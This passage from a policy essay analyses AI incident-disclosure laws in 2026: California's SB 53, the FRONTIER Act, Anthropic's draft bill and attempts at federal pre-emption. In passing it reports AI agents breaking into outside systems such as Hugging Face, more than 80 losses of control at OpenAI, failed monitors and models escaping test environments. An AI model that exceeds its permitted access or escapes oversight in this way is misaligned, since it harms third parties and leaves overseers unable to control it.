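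SB 53 appears to have had almost no direct effect on the public disclosure of incidents. The law was in force all year, yet according to Reuters, developers often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI's disclosures improved in August and September, after the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki incident had embarrassed it. If SB 53 had been the cause, disclosures should have started improving in January and improved most in the areas the law covers.

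The prospect of a stricter law is harder to rule out as a reason for disclosing more. By August, OpenAI was asking for a stronger SB 53, and it had good reason to expect one. Varona reports that on November 18, California recommended new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. A company that expects such rules may disclose more to influence them or to look responsible while legislators decide.

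The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary could provide better evidence, even if it gave only the number of reports. If the office received only two or three reports from the whole industry in a year when OpenAI alone counted more than 80 losses of control, legislators would have a strong reason to rewrite the definition.

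## Do growing capabilities make legal requirements necessary?

A better definition of an incident would repair one part of one state's law. The broader argument for compulsory disclosure starts from the growth in what AI models can do:

1. As models become more capable, they could do more harm, and much of it would fall on people who aren't customers.
2. The more alarming a developer's findings are, the more it costs the developer to publish them.
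3. More developers will build dangerous models, including some that have promised nothing.
4. Governments need evidence about the dangers before they can choose further rules.
5. Governments should therefore make disclosure compulsory.

Events in 2026 support some of these premises much better than others. The conclusion also depends on mandatory disclosure working reasonably well, which none of the premises shows.

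### Harm to people who aren't customers

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to CSIS, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organizations in April, could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. Four months later, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold. Developers benefit from impressive claims about their products, but Irregular's tests of Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones.

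The year's incidents mostly affected outsiders. Hugging Face, the German wiki and the Australian government suffered because an AI agent working for somebody else reached their systems. As more of the possible harm falls on outsiders, customers have less reason to pay for the safety that would prevent it.

So far, none of this harm has been catastrophic. The incidents that leading developers have disclosed include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But a year or two without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if the chance of one were 5% a year, there would be a 77% chance of none in five years. The premise is well supported on what models could do and who would suffer, but the size of the risk is still a matter of judgement.

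### What candour costs

An alarming finding can be expensive because the developer has to respond to it. OpenAI said that its stricter security for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Publishing the finding also carries legal risk, and plaintiffs have already quoted Anthropic's warnings in a lawsuit against the company.

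Governments may also react. On June 12, the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company that calls its model dangerous gives officials a reason to restrict it, though it is unclear how much Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the government's decision.

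However, some alarming findings are good advertising. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of using frightening scenarios as a "marketing ploy". A model that can find thousands of security flaws is worth a lot to companies that want to fix them. A developer gets no such benefit from announcing that its monitors failed or that it lost control of its agents. The premise is therefore more convincing for failures of control than for high capability, although OpenAI published two embarrassing cases of such failures within weeks in October.

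Making disclosure compulsory wouldn't remove these disadvantages, and developers might avoid looking for bad news unless the law also required testing. In its Advanced AI Framework in June, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

### Developers that have promised nothing

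Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. CSIS says that no authority could have compelled it to withhold the model, and that another company might have decided differently. The first claim is slightly too strong, since the export controls in June showed that the government could restrict a model when it wanted to. But officials were using a power over exports to deal with a safety problem, and nothing obliged them to act.

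The number of developers that could face such a decision is growing. In May, Epoch AI listed around fifteen models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations, just below the threshold in the American laws, and three above it. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent only $6 million on its R1 model, although CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, if the developer had built models costing more than $100 million in total in the past year.

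This premise supports broader laws than states have passed. California can regulate a foreign developer that does business there, but it has little power over one that puts a model's weights online and earns nothing in the state. Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that use more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded company before it sold anything. It would still not cover a cheap but dangerous model, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

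### Evidence for later rules

Legislators can use disclosed incidents almost immediately. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, six members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier developers. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the six, Erin Houchin, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill grew out of a draft published in June and wasn't inspired by the attack, but the attack gave its sponsors a concrete example. They could use that example because Hugging Face had detected the attack and disclosed it.

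Governments can get evidence without requiring companies to publish it. The federal testing agreements let officials examine models before release, but they are voluntary, so companies can withdraw, and state legislators and independent researchers don't see the results. The need for evidence is a strong argument for requiring companies to report to governments and a somewhat weaker one for requiring them to publish. Publication matters mainly because officials may miss problems that outsiders would notice.

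### Objections to compulsory disclosure

A law written now could keep requiring today's tests after they stop being useful. The state laws avoid this by not naming any tests, and AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for similar reasons. But such laws can still entrench bad definitions. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards the final version of SB 53. New York's law ended up with almost the same narrow definition of an incident as SB 53.

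One remedy is an expiry date. The transparency and audit rules in the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date would force Congress to review the rules, but it would also let opponents end them by blocking a vote. Letting an agency update definitions seems better, provided it must explain its changes and courts can review them.

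Publication might also help attackers. Anthropic would let developers redact trade secrets and details that could seriously endanger public safety, national security or the security of a model. The developer would have to state what kind of information it had removed, and an outside evaluator would publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also proposes that someone who reads only the public version of a risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything. This is a useful test, and a developer can usually meet it without publishing instructions, because most readers need the reasoning rather than the method an attacker would need. But the developer can't hide everything useful to attackers, since thieves who read that a model is excellent at hacking will know it is worth stealing.

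Some critics worry that companies will disclose only what the law requires. Anthropic's own proposal, for example, would require risk reports every six months, while the company currently promises one every three to six months, so it could publish less often and still comply. In the first year of SB 53, however, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish far more than the law required. Both were under heavy scrutiny and may publish less when it fades. Even a modest legal minimum would still increase disclosure by developers that publish nothing.

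Compliance is also easier for large companies. When OpenAI opposed new state requirements in 2025, it told Newsom that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs. A year later, it asked California for stricter rules. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, warned that these could create a "moat" around established developers, but said they might be necessary anyway.

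How much compliance costs protect large developers from smaller competitors depends on where the duties start. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. The burden is uneven, but a company with $500 million in revenue is not an early-stage startup. The objection that such costs favor large developers is stronger against continuous monitoring during training, which could cost much more than writing reports.

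Companies that operate nationally complain about conflicting state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Only a handful concerned frontier developers. At the debate that Keith covered, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but they are unrelated to catastrophic risk. The frontier laws mostly overlap. For example, a developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send a similar report to California well before its 15-day deadline.

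State AI laws also face constitutional objections. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state AI bills impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh their local benefits, which the Constitution can forbid. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the article. This kind of argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the farms the law affected were in other states.

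Free-speech law may be a bigger obstacle. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include factual and uncontroversial information about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its model's score on a virology test is a fact, but that whether the model poses a catastrophic risk is an opinion the state can't make it express.

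California could reply that SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds and reach their own conclusions, but it is unclear whether a court would find that sufficient. Requirements to publish test results and report incidents would probably be easier to defend than requirements to publish a judgement about risk.

### Is disclosure too weak?

Other critics think that disclosure laws require too little. Warning the public about a model that could kill thousands of people does little to protect them. The argument for disclosure starts from the premise that possible harm is growing, but that premise more directly supports limits on what developers can release. CSIS argues that only a binding law can guarantee that a developer will hold back a dangerous model. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required this, but legislators removed the provision.

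In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing and compared it to the technical checks aircraft must pass before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In its framework, Anthropic says that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI".

The main difficulty with licensing AI models before release is that regulators would have no agreed standard of safety and would need tests on which models may soon score near the maximum. Aircraft inspectors can rely on decades of evidence from crashes and engineering research. Licensing before release would also miss problems that appear later. Aalok Mehta, who co-wrote the CSIS report, has written that it "can only be part of the story".

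Anthropic suggests a way for a government agency to act without setting a full safety standard. The agency could step in for any of four reasons:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator wasn't qualified or sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

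Officials can check the first three without deciding how dangerous the model is. For example, if a developer gave its evaluator only three days with a new model, the agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying further models until it allowed a proper evaluation. This design is sensible while the science is immature, but it depends heavily on evaluators. Anthropic recognizes that companies might look for lenient ones, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases. There are currently too few evaluators for that to work well.

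### What the developers and the White House want

OpenAI's position on legal requirements has changed several times. It supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, then lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In early June 2026 it published its own proposal, in which outside evaluators could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). On August 21, a month after it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity.

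OpenAI had just paid for much of this monitoring, so a law would impose similar costs on its competitors. OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair. These motives don't make the proposal a bad one. The warnings OpenAI missed between May and July came during testing, the stage at which it now wants monitoring to be compulsory.

Meta showed its position most clearly in 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has released many models with open weights, and once others have copied the weights, it can't withdraw them. It therefore has more to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic from a law that lets regulators order a model off the market.

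The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. It wants American companies to stay ahead of China and opposes rules it thinks would slow them down. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the government was considering an order to put models with major security implications through a process before release. The order it issued in June and the White House accord of September both make participation voluntary.

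But the administration also forced Anthropic to suspend its models that same month. A company can agree to every voluntary measure and still face a sudden restriction under a law written for another purpose, so developers might reasonably prefer mandatory rules they can read in advance.

AEI and CSIS don't sell AI, but they have political leanings. AEI generally favours free markets. CSIS's other author, Laura Caroli, advises the European Parliament's Socialists and Democrats group, which supported the EU's AI Act. They still agree that some disclosure should be compulsory, although CSIS thinks disclosure may not be enough.

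### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would turn many of the state requirements into federal law and add a power to stop dangerous models. Regulators could adjust the act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents. State attorneys general could choose to receive those reports. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California sets none.

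Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and justify the order afterwards at an expedited hearing. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Ignoring one order for 30 days could cost up to $300 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

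In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act as introduced and with Anthropic's June framework.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | An agency, possibly only through a court | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
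| Grounds for stopping it | Inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Outside evaluators | Independent and qualified; licensing is one option | Licensed | Registered, with no licence |
| State laws on frontier AI | Remain unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Federal law overrides state rules in the same three areas |

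The bill only partly reflects Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, although The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework. The framework did list court approval among several ways to prevent abuse of power. But it would also have let the government act against a developer that avoided a proper evaluation, without having to prove that a disaster was imminent.

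Proving imminence could be very difficult, because a model might make a biological weapon much easier to build for years before anyone tried. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was close as well as serious, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

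Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim thinks this rigidity is indefensible in a bill that also overrides state laws, because only Congress could then strengthen the rules. The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on some points, including companies' security and models that escape their test environments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

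Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power to stop a model. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its models in June. Under the draft, no other federal department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, which might have prevented the June action. Because officials have treated Anthropic unpredictably, it has good reason to want a judge involved. But a court procedure could protect it from arbitrary orders without such a high threshold for intervention, and the framework shows that Anthropic knew how to design such a procedure.

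### Attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In 2025 and 2026, supporters of a single national standard tried several ways to do this through Congress or to get a similar result without it.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A 10-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some broadband funding | States and members of both parties objected |
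| March 2026 | A White House outline for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress did not enact it |
| June 2026 | A three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, in a House discussion draft | 203 state legislators opposed it, and the FRONTIER Act replaced it |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws | The commission invited comments |
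| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act's limits on state duties | One of its lead sponsors is rewriting them |

The executive branch has a weak legal case for overriding state AI laws on its own. A president can tell government lawyers to sue a state but can't repeal its laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this point about the December order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the Federal Trade Commission can't override state law either (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

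Pressure can still stop or weaken state AI legislation without a court ruling. The White House letter opposing Utah's transparency bill helped to stop the bill. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided.

The case for pre-emption by Congress is more credible, because harm from a frontier model could cross state borders and one expert agency might do better than fifty small ones. The CCIA claims that pre-emption would also save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is additional tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumptions about growth. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the frontier laws affect only a few companies.

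A federal law could leave people with less protection than they have now. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' "floor" into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call (2026). In June, Anthropic also opposed pre-empting any state authority unless Congress passed a rigorous law. After advocates criticized Anthropic's October draft, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

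On November 19, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democratic sponsor, proposed a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. This would answer Carson's objection, but courts might struggle to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report any loss of control, while a state gave them 72 hours but required a report only if someone was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its law would cover fewer incidents. Congress could avoid the problem by having courts compare each requirement separately, or by letting both laws apply, since a company can comply with both.

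### Congress in December 2026

The midterm elections in November made a stronger federal bill more likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to cover more incidents and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The existing bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

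Senate Republican leader John Thune has worked with Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate bill on catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write legislation and respond to incidents.

Democrats can't pass a strict law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill he would sign might have to include more pre-emption than most Democrats want.

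States may therefore act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill, plans to reintroduce it. At the December debate, he criticized the idea of freezing state laws for three years, calling that length of time "a lifetime in AI".
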